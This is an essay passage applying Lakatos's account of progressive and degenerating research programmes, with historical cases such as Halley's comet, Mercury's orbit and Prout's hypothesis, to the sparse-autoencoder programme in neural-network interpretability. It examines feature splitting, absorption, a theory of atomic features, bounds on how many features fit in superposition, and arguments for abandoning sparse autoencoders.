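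The plan also matters when appraising a programme. Lakatos counted a programme as degenerating if it predicted new facts only through a series of unrelated patches. He thought this explained why Max Planck was unhappy with his own 1900 radiation formula. The formula was testable, but Planck found it arbitrary.

### Halley's comet and Mercury's orbit

When Newton published his theory of gravitation in the 1680s, many people believed comets were warnings from God, and Johannes Kepler had thought they moved in straight lines. If Newton was right, some comets should follow long ellipses and come back. Edmond Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had taken nearly the same path. He concluded that they were a single comet and predicted that it would return around the end of 1758, which it did, after both he and Newton had died.

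In his BBC radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) said that Halley had calculated the comet's return to the minute, which is a considerable exaggeration. The most precise prediction came from Alexis Clairaut, who calculated that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would make this orbit about 618 days longer than the last. He expected the comet to pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, and it did so on 13 March. Clairaut's result is arguably better evidence for Newton than the return itself, because anyone who had noticed the three earlier dates could have guessed a fourth without a theory of gravity, but not the delay.

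The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun, the perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported that it moves slightly faster than the pull of the known planets can explain. The modern figure for the excess is 43 arcseconds per century, a little over a hundredth of a degree.

Le Verrier had dealt with a similar problem before. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, he and John Couch Adams each calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to the predicted place. Le Verrier tried the same repair for Mercury by proposing a small planet, Vulcan, even closer to the Sun. Both repairs left Newton's laws unchanged and predicted something new, so both were theoretically progressive, even though nobody ever found Vulcan.

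Astronomers kept Newton's theory anyway, and by Lakatos's standards they were right to. The programme had a long record of confirmed predictions, and an astronomer who gave it up in 1859 would have had no better way to calculate an orbit. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, remarks that even if Mercury's orbit refuted Newton's theory, only Einstein's theory made people reject it. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, accounted for the 43 arcseconds. It also explained what Newton's theory had got right and predicted how much the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, which astronomers confirmed during the eclipse of 1919. For Lakatos, a rival must explain a programme's successes and predict more in order to eliminate it.

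### What counts as a new fact

These verdicts depend on what makes a fact new, and philosophers have defined this in at least three ways:

- Nobody knew the fact when the theory was proposed.
- Rival theories did not predict it, or even ruled it out.
- The theorist did not use it in building the theory.

The return of Halley's comet was new in all three senses. But it isn't obvious why the date of a discovery should matter, and John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes both objected that how well evidence supports a theory can't depend on whether the evidence or the theory came first. In his 1970 essay, Lakatos mostly judges novelty by comparison with rival theories, and defines novel facts as those the earlier theory made improbable or ruled out.

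Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel for a theory if it wasn't among the problems the theory was designed to solve. John Worrall, another colleague, developed this idea by asking whether the theorist needed the fact to construct the theory, for example to set an adjustable parameter. By this test, the date of a discovery matters only because a theorist can't use a fact that is still unknown. Suppose someone draws a straight line through two measurements. The fit is no evidence that the true relationship is a straight line, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points. If a third measurement also falls on the line, that is evidence, even if someone made the measurement a century earlier, provided that nobody used it to draw the line.

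The choice between these senses changes the verdict on general relativity between 1915 and 1919, when Mercury's orbit was its main empirical success:

- If a new fact must be unknown, Mercury doesn't count, because astronomers had known about the excess for 56 years. General relativity then had no confirmed new prediction until the eclipse, and until 1919 it was degenerating by Lakatos's definition.
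- If a new fact is one that rivals did not predict, Mercury counts, because Newton's theory with the known planets gave the wrong figure. General relativity was then progressive from the start.
- If the theorist must not have used the fact, the answer depends on what "used" means.

Einstein wrote to a friend in 1907 that he hoped a new theory of gravitation would explain Mercury's orbit. Around 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated the orbit from an earlier version of the theory, and according to *Einstein-Besso on the Mercury Perihelion*, Einstein sent Besso the manuscript early in 1914 and urged him to finish it. MathPages' *Conquering the Perihelion* attributes the speed of his final calculation in 1915 to this practice. Because Mercury was one of the problems he hoped to solve, it doesn't count on a strict reading of Zahar's wording. It does count in Worrall's sense, because the theory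 has no adjustable number that Einstein could have set to get 43 arcseconds per century. The figure follows from the theory, the mass of the Sun and the size and shape of Mercury's orbit.

Worrall's sense seems the best guide to whether a success is evidence, though it leaves one gap. Einstein's earlier version of the theory gave only 18 arcseconds for Mercury, and he later listed this among his reasons for abandoning it. So Mercury may have helped him choose which theory to keep, even though he didn't use it to set a number in the theory. If he had tried a hundred theories and kept the one that fitted, the fit would have been weak evidence. But he tried only a few and had other reasons for dropping the earlier one, so the gap probably matters little here.

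Lakatos sometimes applied a looser standard than any of these definitions. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, and Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom implied the same formula. Lakatos argued that Bohr had predicted a different fact, about the energies of electrons, which scientists could recognise as new only after Bohr's programme had succeeded elsewhere. This standard is hard to apply to a young programme, since nearly any theory gives old observations a new description.

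### Feyerabend's objection

Lakatos's reliance on hindsight was the target of his friend and rival Paul Feyerabend. In "Consolations for the Specialist", an essay in the same 1970 volume, Feyerabend argued roughly as follows:

1. Lakatos judges a programme only after it has had time to develop.
2. A programme that appears to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance.
3. The verdict "degenerating" therefore can't tell anyone to stop unless it comes with a time limit.
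4. Any time limit is arbitrary, because someone who is allowed to wait that long can always ask to wait a little longer.
5. So the standard either forbids nothing or, with a time limit, condemns theories too soon, which was Lakatos's own complaint about simple falsificationism.

Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos had kept his standards only as a "verbal ornament".

One of Lakatos's own historical examples shows that programmes can recover. In 1815 the physician William Prout proposed that all atoms are made of hydrogen atoms, so that every atomic weight should be a whole number on a scale where hydrogen weighs 1. But chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5. In 1860, after careful measurements, Jean Stas declared that the idea had no foundation. In the twentieth century, chemists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture. About three quarters of its atoms weigh close to 35 and the rest close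 to 37, which gives an average of about 35.5. Prout's supporters could not have found this by purifying chlorine more carefully, because the two kinds of atom behave almost identically in chemical reactions.

Lakatos concluded that there was never a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme. He also admitted that he had tidied up the story. Prout himself had denied that there were any anomalies and claimed that chlorine weighed exactly 36. This makes the case poor evidence that scientists follow Lakatos's rules, but Feyerabend's objection depends only on the fact that the programme later recovered.

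### Keeping the score

In an essay first published in 1971, Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do. He argued that a researcher can reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they don't deny its poor record or understate the risk. He also thought the scores of rival programmes should be publicly displayed. Lakatos planned a longer reply, to appear alongside Feyerabend's case against method, but he died in February 1974 before writing it (Motterlini, 2013).

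Lakatos concedes a good deal in this reply. In his 1970 essay, he said that rejecting a programme means deciding to stop working on it. By 1971 he no longer required researchers to stop working on a programme judged to be degenerating, so Feyerabend was right that the standard doesn't determine when an individual researcher should give up.

Having to keep an honest record still restricts what researchers may say. They can't leave out failed predictions, present a repair made after the event as a prediction, or call a programme progressive when it has only caught up with known facts. People break these rules often enough to make them worth having, and researchers can follow them without knowing whether the programme will recover. The record can be useful even if some entries need correcting later, as Lakatos thought the one for Balmer's formula did.

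Lakatos also gave institutions advice that is harder to defend. He thought journals should generally refuse papers from people who stick to a degenerating programme, and research foundations should refuse them money. This amounts to a time limit for a programme that needs laboratories or computers. If funders had applied the rule to Prout's supporters in 1860, they might have ended a programme that Lakatos thought nobody had good reason to eliminate. He conceded that such decisions could be controversial and would take common sense.

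Funders can answer Feyerabend's question of why they shouldn't wait a little longer by pointing out that waiting uses resources. Suppose another year of work costs 1 unit and has a 5% chance of producing a recovery worth 10. The expected gain is 0.5, which is less than the cost, so the funder should decline, assuming the year would produce nothing else of value. The programme could still recover, and the funder can reconsider if someone finds a cheaper experiment. The budget and the alternatives therefore determine the time limit, and the programme's record is useful mainly for estimating the chance of recovery.

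### Is progress a reason to accept a programme or to pursue it?

Lakatos's terms don't settle this, because he used "accept" for admitting a theory as scientific and "reject" for ceasing to work on it. Both are closer to judgements about pursuit than to acceptance, meaning relying on a theory as if it were true. Laudan, who judged whether a programme was worth pursuing by its rate of progress, separated pursuit from acceptance more clearly.

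Theoretical progress alone is a reason to pursue a programme, but not to accept it. A revision that makes new predictions gives researchers something to test, but those predictions may all be false. For example, astronomers had good reason to look for the planet Vulcan, but it didn't exist.

Confirmed predictions are also a reason to keep pursuing a programme, since one that has produced discoveries may produce more. They are less clearly a reason to accept it. Lakatos thought his rules could connect success with truth only if one added the principle that following them tends to bring theories closer to the truth. Without this principle, he wrote, science is just a game. He also thought that a brilliant group with enough money might find new confirming evidence for almost any programme, however fantastic.

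That last remark is a problem for anyone who treats progress as evidence of truth, but a full record of successes and failures largely solves it. Suppose a false theory leads to 20 independent predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true by luck. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If supporters announce a successful new prediction without mentioning the failures, the announcement is weak evidence for the theory, with a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.14. If they made only one prediction and it came true, the ratio could be as high as 10. Readers therefore need a public record of every attempt to judge how strongly a success supports a theory.

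A success also supports only the assumptions that produced it. Newton believed in absolute space, a fixed background against which things are truly at rest or in motion. Clairaut's calculation would have given the same result without that belief, so the comet's return was evidence for the law of gravitation but not for absolute space. This matters especially for a hard core, because researchers blame failures on the belt, and if they also credit every success to the core, its support can only grow.

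When scientists can test a theory directly, they don't need to decide how strongly its programme's record supports it. For a long time nobody could test directly for atoms. Einstein's 1905 theory of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, predicted how far the particles should drift if molecules were knocking them about. Jean Perrin's measurements a few years later matched the prediction and persuaded most of the remaining doubters, although nobody had seen an atom. The prediction depended on molecules being real, so the match would have been an odd coincidence if they weren't.

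The packing claim, that real networks store features in superposition, is in a similar position, because researchers have no agreed way to count a language model's features directly. If progress were only a reason to pursue a theory, even an excellent record of predictions would justify only further work on the claim. Confirmed predictions could partly make up for the lack of a direct count if they can also support acceptance. But those predictions would have to depend on superposition itself, so that they would probably fail if networks stored their features in some other way.

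## Whether the sparse-dictionary programme is progressing

Lakatos's test starts from a programme's hard core, and researchers who study networks with sparse dictionaries have never agreed on theirs. It could be the packing claim, that real networks store features in superposition, or the recovery claim, that trained dictionaries find the network's own features. Judging progress requires choosing between them first, because the same experiment can be progress for a programme built on packing and a serious setback for one built on recovery.

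### Two candidates for the hard core

With superposition as the core, everything about the dictionaries belongs to the protective belt, including the sparse autoencoder (SAE), its size and sparsity penalty, and the assumption that each feature is a single direction. Researchers can therefore replace the SAE with a completely different algorithm and still work in the same programme.

If the programme's core is the claim that SAEs recover features, the protective belt contains only the encoder's design, the number of latents, how many of them are active at once, and the training data. Superposition is then a reason to expect the method to work, and anyone who gives up SAEs has left the programme.

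Suppose every SAE design fails to recover the features in artificial data built to have features in superposition. Researchers whose core assumption is superposition will look for a better algorithm, and may count learning where SAEs fail as progress. If their core assumption is instead that SAEs recover features, they have to find settings in which SAEs succeed, and if no such settings exist, the assumption is false.

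How people respond to a failure is good evidence of which core they hold. Shi and colleagues argue that the documented failures concern an estimator or a way of scoring it, whereas superposition is a property of how a network assigns directions to features. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that the poor performance of SAEs on unfamiliar inputs does not count against superposition. In both arguments, superposition is the thesis that Lakatos's negative heuristic protects. People who design new SAEs usually work as if recovery were the core, because each repair keeps the autoencoder and changes something around it.

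### Splitting

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, several narrower latents often replace a single broad one, which is called feature splitting. An early interpretation was that larger dictionaries simply show finer detail.

Makelov and colleagues (2025), whose results Shi and colleagues summarise, showed that a dictionary can split features even when they contain no finer detail. They drew points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, so the data had exactly two features. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents still had a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two.

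Leask and colleagues (2025) asked whether latents are "canonical" units, meaning unique, complete and atomic. To test completeness, they moved latents from a large dictionary into a smaller one trained on the same activations. Latents unlike any in the smaller dictionary reduced its squared error by about 10% in total, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. To test atomicity, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. Using about four of its own latents per direction, it explained 55% of the directions' variance, which suggests that many latents are compounds of simpler ones. As Shi and colleagues point out, this second SAE only rebuilt the dictionary's weights, so it doesn't show that the network uses the simpler parts.

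One repair is the Matryoshka SAE. Its first few latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, and so does each larger group that contains them. This should preserve broad latents in a large dictionary. But the design imposes a hierarchy, so finding one in the trained dictionary doesn't show that the network has it.

### Absorption

A latent can also fail to activate on some inputs where its feature is present. Chanin and colleagues (2025), as presented by Shi and colleagues, traced some of these gaps to the sparsity penalty. Suppose one latent stands for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". On the word "short", both features are present at strength 1, so h = w₁ + w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular.

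An SAE that keeps the two features apart activates both latents, with a penalty of 2λ. If it instead gives the "short" latent the direction w₁ + w₂, which has length √2, and leaves the S latent inactive on this word, the reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The "short" latent has then absorbed the general feature. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the S latent would miss the problem, because those texts exclude the cases where it should activate but doesn't.

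In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A latent for "short" fired instead, and removing it sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, while removing any other latent had almost no effect. The average rate of this failure, which they call absorption, reached about 35% across their dictionaries, though that figure depends on thresholds they set by hand and on a single spelling task.

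The calculation uses two perpendicular features in two dimensions, so absorption can occur without superposition. Absorption is therefore a serious anomaly for the claim that SAEs recover features, but not for the superposition hypothesis.

### Hedging and the wrong sparsity

Another error, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging, occurs when a dictionary has too few latents. It can then reduce its reconstruction error by merging features that tend to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE with plenty of latents also merges these features if its L0, the number of latents it can use at once, is too low.

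The smallest experiment had five perpendicular features, with two present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. Another SAE started at the correct solution but with its L0 set to 1.8, and training moved it away. When feature 0 tended to occur with the other four, the latents for those four each picked up a little of its direction. When it tended not to occur with them, they picked up a little of the opposite direction. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature if the two topics rarely occur together.

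A larger experiment had 50 features, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary with the correct directions. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, where the correct dictionary would look worse than the wrong one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it wherever it starts.

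The proposed fix is to match L0 to the data. When latents mix the same features, their directions become more alike, so the average similarity between pairs of directions should be lowest at the correct L0, and in the artificial data it was. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and the latents did best on more than 100 probing tasks at around the same L0. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100.

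This is a genuine prediction, and it held fairly well, though less closely than in the artificial data. In one Gemma layer, the similarity curve was nearly flat over a wide range, and its lowest point was not where probing performance peaked. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. The measure can't show that a dictionary is correct, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular and would also score well.

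A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may return the wrong feature strengths even when it has the right directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* derives the best solution for a simple SAE on superposed data and finds that it returns the wrong strengths unless features almost never occur together. For three features arranged in a triangle, for example, strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 come back as 0.3, 0 and 0. The paper's proposed repair gives less weight to errors in the dimensions that mix the most features. This made latents more interpretable, which is weak evidence that the SAE recovered the underlying features.

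### Features that are not single directions

Engels and colleagues found that language models represent days of the week and months of the year as points on circles, which is an anomaly for any dictionary whose features are single directions. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying just the circular part of an activation from one prompt to another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer. GPT-2 small has equally clean circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so a clean circle doesn't show that a model can use it.

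Bhalla and colleagues (2026), whom Shi and colleagues also discuss, trained SAEs of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many latents it took to rebuild such shapes. The reconstructions kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions each shape occupied. Single latents covered short stretches of a curve. To represent calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents for the last digit and others for the decade.

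The programme can be repaired by treating a group of latents as the feature. Bhalla and colleagues identified the groups for colours, days and temperatures by measuring which latents fire together, but could not do so by comparing the latents' directions. If superposition is the programme's core claim, this is a small change, because networks can pack planes as well as lines into overlapping spaces. It is a bigger concession for the claim that SAEs recover features, because an accurate description of one latent may then describe only part of a feature.

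The repairs differ a good deal in how much they predicted:

| Anomaly | Repair | New prediction | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Treat narrower latents as finer features | Each should have its own effect on the model | Shi and colleagues found no study showing this for the GPT-2 latents that Makelov and colleagues examined |
| Splitting and absorption | Matryoshka SAEs | Broad latents should survive in large dictionaries | Partly: absorption worsened with size in every other design tested, but the design missed over 90% of known features in synthetic data |
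| Absorption | Blame the penalty on overlapping categories | The narrow latent should carry the missing feature | Yes, for one latent in one dictionary |
| Hedging and low L0 | Match L0 to the data | Directions should be least alike where probing is best | Roughly, in two language models |
| Wrong strengths | Reweight the reconstruction error | Latents should be clearer | Yes, but on measures that are weak evidence of recovery |
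| Circles and curves | Group latents that fire together | Groups should match known concepts | Yes, for three concepts in one model |

Every repair in the table made some prediction, so none is as empty as the "superthread". But the repairs are mostly unrelated to one another, which is the kind of patchwork that Lakatos counted as degenerating. Until recently, the programme had no theory from which they followed.

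### The atomic theory

In 2026, three researchers at Cornell University released *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. The theory has a single postulate, which is an exact version of the linear representation hypothesis. Under this postulate, each activation vector is a sum of at most K feature directions, drawn from a fixed list of M and each multiplied by a positive strength. M can be much larger than the number of dimensions. The directions must also be spread out enough that two different combinations of K features never produce the same vector.

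The uniqueness theorem concerns rival dictionaries that fit every activation perfectly. If the texts contain a rich enough mix of features, then:

- a rival with M directions and at most K in use at once must be the same dictionary in a different order;
- no rival can make do with fewer than K at once, whatever its size;
- a rival with fewer than M directions must sometimes use at least 2K at once.

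The researchers therefore call the features atomic. The theorem doesn't show that atoms exist, because it depends on the postulate. The researchers admit that such a strong conclusion could be a reason to doubt the postulate.

A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers real dictionaries, which are too small and have some error. If a dictionary has the correct sparsity but only m entries, fewer than M, and its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, then it recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds some constant times the combined frequency of all atoms after the m-th most common. Larger dictionaries therefore recover more atoms, starting with the most common.

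The researchers explain the idea with a game about vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might save space by coining the word "sidewalktree". But they would also need a word for "no sidewalk" to describe a tree on its own, so they would save nothing. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are better if the two sometimes occur apart.

The guarantee is modest. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to √m, where m is the dictionary size. The constant is unknown, but if it were 1, the guarantee would cover 64 atoms in a dictionary of 4,096 and about 360 in one of 131,072. Simulated SAEs recovered many more.

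A third theorem extends the result to hierarchies, in which a general feature such as "pet" is present whenever "dog" or "cat" is. A large enough dictionary should have one latent that fires for all pets and others that fire only for particular kinds. AI systems proved the final versions of these theorems, and the researchers verified the proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language.

Three predictions follow:

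1. Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.
2. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share many latents.
3. Sufficiently large dictionaries should contain both general features and their special cases, even if the general ones disappear at intermediate sizes.

These are novel in the sense Lakatos mostly used, because they went against the prevailing view that latents are unstable and only get narrower as dictionaries grow.

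### What the tests found

The tests used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for search and comparison. The vectors have 3,072 dimensions in Google's Gemini model and 4,096 in Nemotron, which is based on Llama. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. They counted two latents as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

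In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of the Gemini latents and 69% of the Nemotron latents had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries. More common features were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle implies.

To test the second prediction, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Any two dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. For comparison, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data varies most. The PCA directions matched at most 15% of the time, and usually about 1%.

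The third test used word beginnings, places and biological species, where the hierarchy is known. On average, the dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents recovered features best at every level. Some general features disappeared and then came back as the dictionaries grew. A Gemini latent for words beginning with "a" fired on 96% of words beginning with "ab" in the smallest dictionary, 24% in one with 2,048 latents, and 95% in the largest.

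The paper attributes this to "molecules", its term for latents that combine several atoms. If a dictionary has only one latent for pets, it learns a general pet latent. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no single latent fires for all pets. With three, it can separate the atoms. This would explain splitting, and probably Leask and colleagues' compounds. It also predicts that the directions of related latents should become less alike in larger dictionaries. The researchers checked this only for the Gemini latents that best detected words beginning with "a" or with letter pairs such as "ab" and "ap". The median similarity between these latents fell from 0.144 in the dictionary with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the one with 131,072.

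### How much the tests support

The return of lost features is the most striking result and the least secure. The largest dictionaries used 128 latents at once and the smallest only 32. When the researchers let the small dictionaries use 128 as well, the "a" latent no longer disappeared. This is consistent with the theory, which requires the correct sparsity, but it means dictionary size alone probably didn't cause the effect. The falling similarity between related latents has the same problem, because the larger of the two dictionaries also used twice as many latents at once.

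All of this evidence comes from embedding models, which are trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Activations inside a model that generates text also have to carry grammar, position and whatever information the next layer uses. The researchers suggest testing those activations next. The findings may not hold there, because Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries trained on such models agreed less from one seed to another.

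Persistence might also fit other accounts, such as the one on which SAEs only sort texts into clusters. The researchers compared their dictionaries with k-means, a standard clustering method, and found that its clusters all shrank as their number grew, whereas larger SAEs kept their broad latents and added narrow ones. That counts against the simplest clustering account. PCA is a weaker control because its directions must be perpendicular and small changes in the data can rotate many of them. Running the persistence test on a network with random weights, whose activations still contain the statistics of real text, would be more informative.

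Persistence also doesn't require superposition, because a network that gave every feature its own perpendicular direction could have as many persistent directions as either model. In Gemini, 73% of the 4,096 latents persist. That is about 2,970 directions, slightly fewer than the model's 3,072 dimensions. Nemotron has about 2,840 persistent directions in 4,096 dimensions.

The second test comes closer to showing superposition, because even 26% of 16,384 latents is about 4,260, which is more than the number of dimensions in either model. But some of the shared latents could be combinations of features. Just 100 perpendicular features can form 4,950 pairs, and if the same pairs are common in different collections of text, dictionaries may learn the same combined directions. To demonstrate superposition, researchers would have to show that the shared latents can vary separately.

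### When the right dictionary works and learned ones do not

Barin-Pacela and colleagues obtained a much less favourable result for SAEs. They tested compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose concept 1 always occurs with concept 2 in training and never with concept 3. A method that has learned only that concepts 1 and 2 go together will fail when concept 1 occurs with concept 3.

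They made artificial activations using between 50 and 10,000 known concepts, more than the number of dimensions, and withheld certain combinations of concepts from training. Then they separated two jobs that an SAE does together, learning the dictionary and working out which entries are active. For the second job they used FISTA, an algorithm that starts afresh on each input and improves its answer step by step.

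FISTA worked on the new combinations at every scale when it used the true dictionary, and a classifier that used its output to detect a concept was about 97% accurate. With an SAE's dictionary, it did barely better than the SAE's own encoder because the learned directions were substantially wrong, and training the SAEs on more data didn't solve the problem.

An older method, which alternates between running FISTA and adjusting the dictionary, did better on small problems. With up to 500 concepts, it beat a linear classifier trained on the activations by 92% to 83%. But at 5,000 concepts, the directions it learned had an average similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones. No method in this study learned a good dictionary at scale, so the difficulty is not limited to SAEs.

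On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, the older method averaged 95.8% accuracy on eight text-classification tasks, compared with 94.6% for an SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. The tests had no withheld combinations because no public benchmark includes them. They therefore show only that the older method is practical for a model of that size.

This result does not contradict the atomic theory. The recovery principle, that good dictionaries find the common atoms, applies only to a dictionary whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. If a dictionary has room for every concept, the best possible error is zero, so the principle does not cover a trained dictionary with any error at all. Nor does it guarantee that training will get close enough to the best solution, and in these experiments training did not.

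The study is a useful diagnosis if superposition is the programme's core, because it shows that superposed features can be recovered and identifies which part of the method needs replacing. But it is a counterexample if the core is the claim that SAEs recover a network's features, because the SAEs missed features that were there to find. On either reading, the study doesn't show whether language models use superposition, since the experimenters put it into the data.

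### How many features could fit

Without looking at any trained network, mathematicians can study how many features a layer could store. The answer depends on how the next layer reads the features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, in which a single dot product can read each feature back. People often treat the two as one hypothesis.

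Let m be the number of features and k the largest number present at once. Classical results show that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough if any method of reading the features is allowed. Garg and colleagues proved that reading them by dot products takes many more dimensions. About k² log m suffice, and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. Adding a ReLU doesn't reduce the number needed by much.

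The number of dimensions needed grows with k², where k is the number of features present together, because those features interfere with one another. If every pair of directions has an overlap of at most μ, k features can disturb a reading by up to kμ, so keeping the error below ε requires μ to be about ε/k. The number of dimensions needed to fit m directions with that little overlap grows as (log m)/μ², which is (k² log m)/ε². For fixed k and ε, the number of features that fit still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

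Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example with a million features, 100 of them present at once. Leaving out constant factors, the formulas give about 920 dimensions if the features can be read by any method and 20,000 if they are read with dot products. A layer with 4,096 dimensions would be large enough for the first case and much too small for the second.

Those bounds protect against the worst possible combination of features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers one fixed combination at a time and assumes that the feature directions are random. Without noise, every reading is then accurate to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if the number of dimensions d satisfies

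d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The number of dimensions needed grows with k, the number of features present at once, rather than with k². For a million features, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, 100 features at once need about 15,300 dimensions, and 20 need about 3,060. Whether 4,096 dimensions are enough therefore depends on how many features are present at once in a real model, which nobody knows. Even if each combination is very likely to work, some can still fail, and Vompa notes that reasoning may depend on unusual combinations, such as "Christmas in July".

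These possibility theorems show that some arrangement of directions would work, but not that training finds it, that language has a million sparse features to store, or that later layers could use that many. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer can compute only as many dot products as it has neurons, far fewer than the number of features it could in principle read.

The theorems are also true whether or not any network uses superposition, so they can't be evidence that one does. They are valuable because they remove an objection to the packing claim, which would have failed if the limit had been barely more than one feature per dimension. They resemble the early steps in Newton's programme, which dealt with theoretical problems rather than observations.

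### The case for each verdict

A defender of the programme can say that it now meets Lakatos's standard for progress. One postulate leads by proof to three predictions that most people in the field would have thought unlikely, and all three did reasonably well in two models. The same theory explains much of the trouble that had seemed unrelated: splitting happens in dictionaries of intermediate size, merged latents appear in dictionaries that are too small or too sparse, and disagreement occurs among rare features that no dictionary is large enough to hold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work on L0 also fits the theory, since the recovery principle requires the correct sparsity. Even the failure on new combinations came with a diagnosis that researchers can act on.

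A critic can reply that none of the confirmed predictions needed superposition, the programme's core, just as Clairaut's calculation of the comet's return didn't need absolute space. Absorption and the main experiments on L0 involve perpendicular features, and the persistence result would be possible without packing. Meanwhile, defenders don't let any failure of an SAE count against superposition. The critic can add that "large enough, with appropriate sparsity" is a convenient condition, because if molecules remain in a dictionary of 131,072 latents, a defender can always ask for a bigger one, and the theory gives no size at which they must be gone.

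If superposition is the core of the programme, the programme seems progressive, but only just. It has produced new predictions and some have come true, which is all Lakatos's definition requires. But the confirmations support the assumption that activations are sparse sums of stable directions, not the further assumption that there are more directions than dimensions. They also come mostly from one recent paper.

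If SAE recovery is the programme's core, whether the programme is progressing depends on how much recovery one claims. The general claim that a trained SAE finds a network's features looks degenerating. Its defenders have had to weaken it from single latents to groups of latents and from any L0 to a carefully chosen one, and they have no answer yet to the wrong directions that SAEs learn at scale. The narrower claim that SAEs find the most common features first is progressive, since it led to the persistence results, though it is a good deal less than people hoped for in 2023.

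A fairly small experiment could change either verdict. Researchers could repeat the persistence test on the internal activations of a text-generating model, with the sparsity fixed in advance, and run the same test on a copy of the model with random weights. It would confirm a prediction of superposition itself if far more latents persisted in the trained model than in the copy, and if the number of persistent latents that could vary separately exceeded the number of dimensions in the layer. If as many latents persisted in the random copy, the persistence found in embedding models would probably reflect the statistics of text more than how networks store features.

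## Arguments for leaving or staying with sparse autoencoders

Research groups have to choose their next project before they know whether the whole programme will succeed. In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which had released the Gemma Scope dictionaries the year before, announced that it was giving research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who wrote the announcement, based the decision on practical work in which a simpler method had done better than SAEs, rather than on anything like Lakatos's test.

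The case for leaving, put together from the announcement and the studies it cites, runs roughly as follows:

1. SAEs lose to simpler methods on practical tasks.
2. If SAEs had found the features that networks really use, they would have won on some of those tasks.
3. So SAEs haven't found those features, and further work on them will probably pay poorly.

Arguments about SAEs involve three separate questions: whether they do worse than other methods today (usefulness), whether they have found the network's features (truth), and whether more work on them will be productive (promise). Someone can agree that SAEs do worse today and still reject any conclusion drawn from that about truth or promise.

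### Probing on 113 datasets

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect some property of the text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They trained ordinary probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on only those. They expected this to help most when data was scarce or unreliable, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful latents is less likely to fit noise.

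Their main test imitates a practitioner who wants the best probe for a task. They pick the best of five ordinary methods on validation data and measure how well it does on new data, then repeat this with SAE probes among the options. When the training data was plentiful and balanced, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class as rare as 5%. SAE probes also did no better than logistic regression when the researchers mislabelled up to half of the examples.

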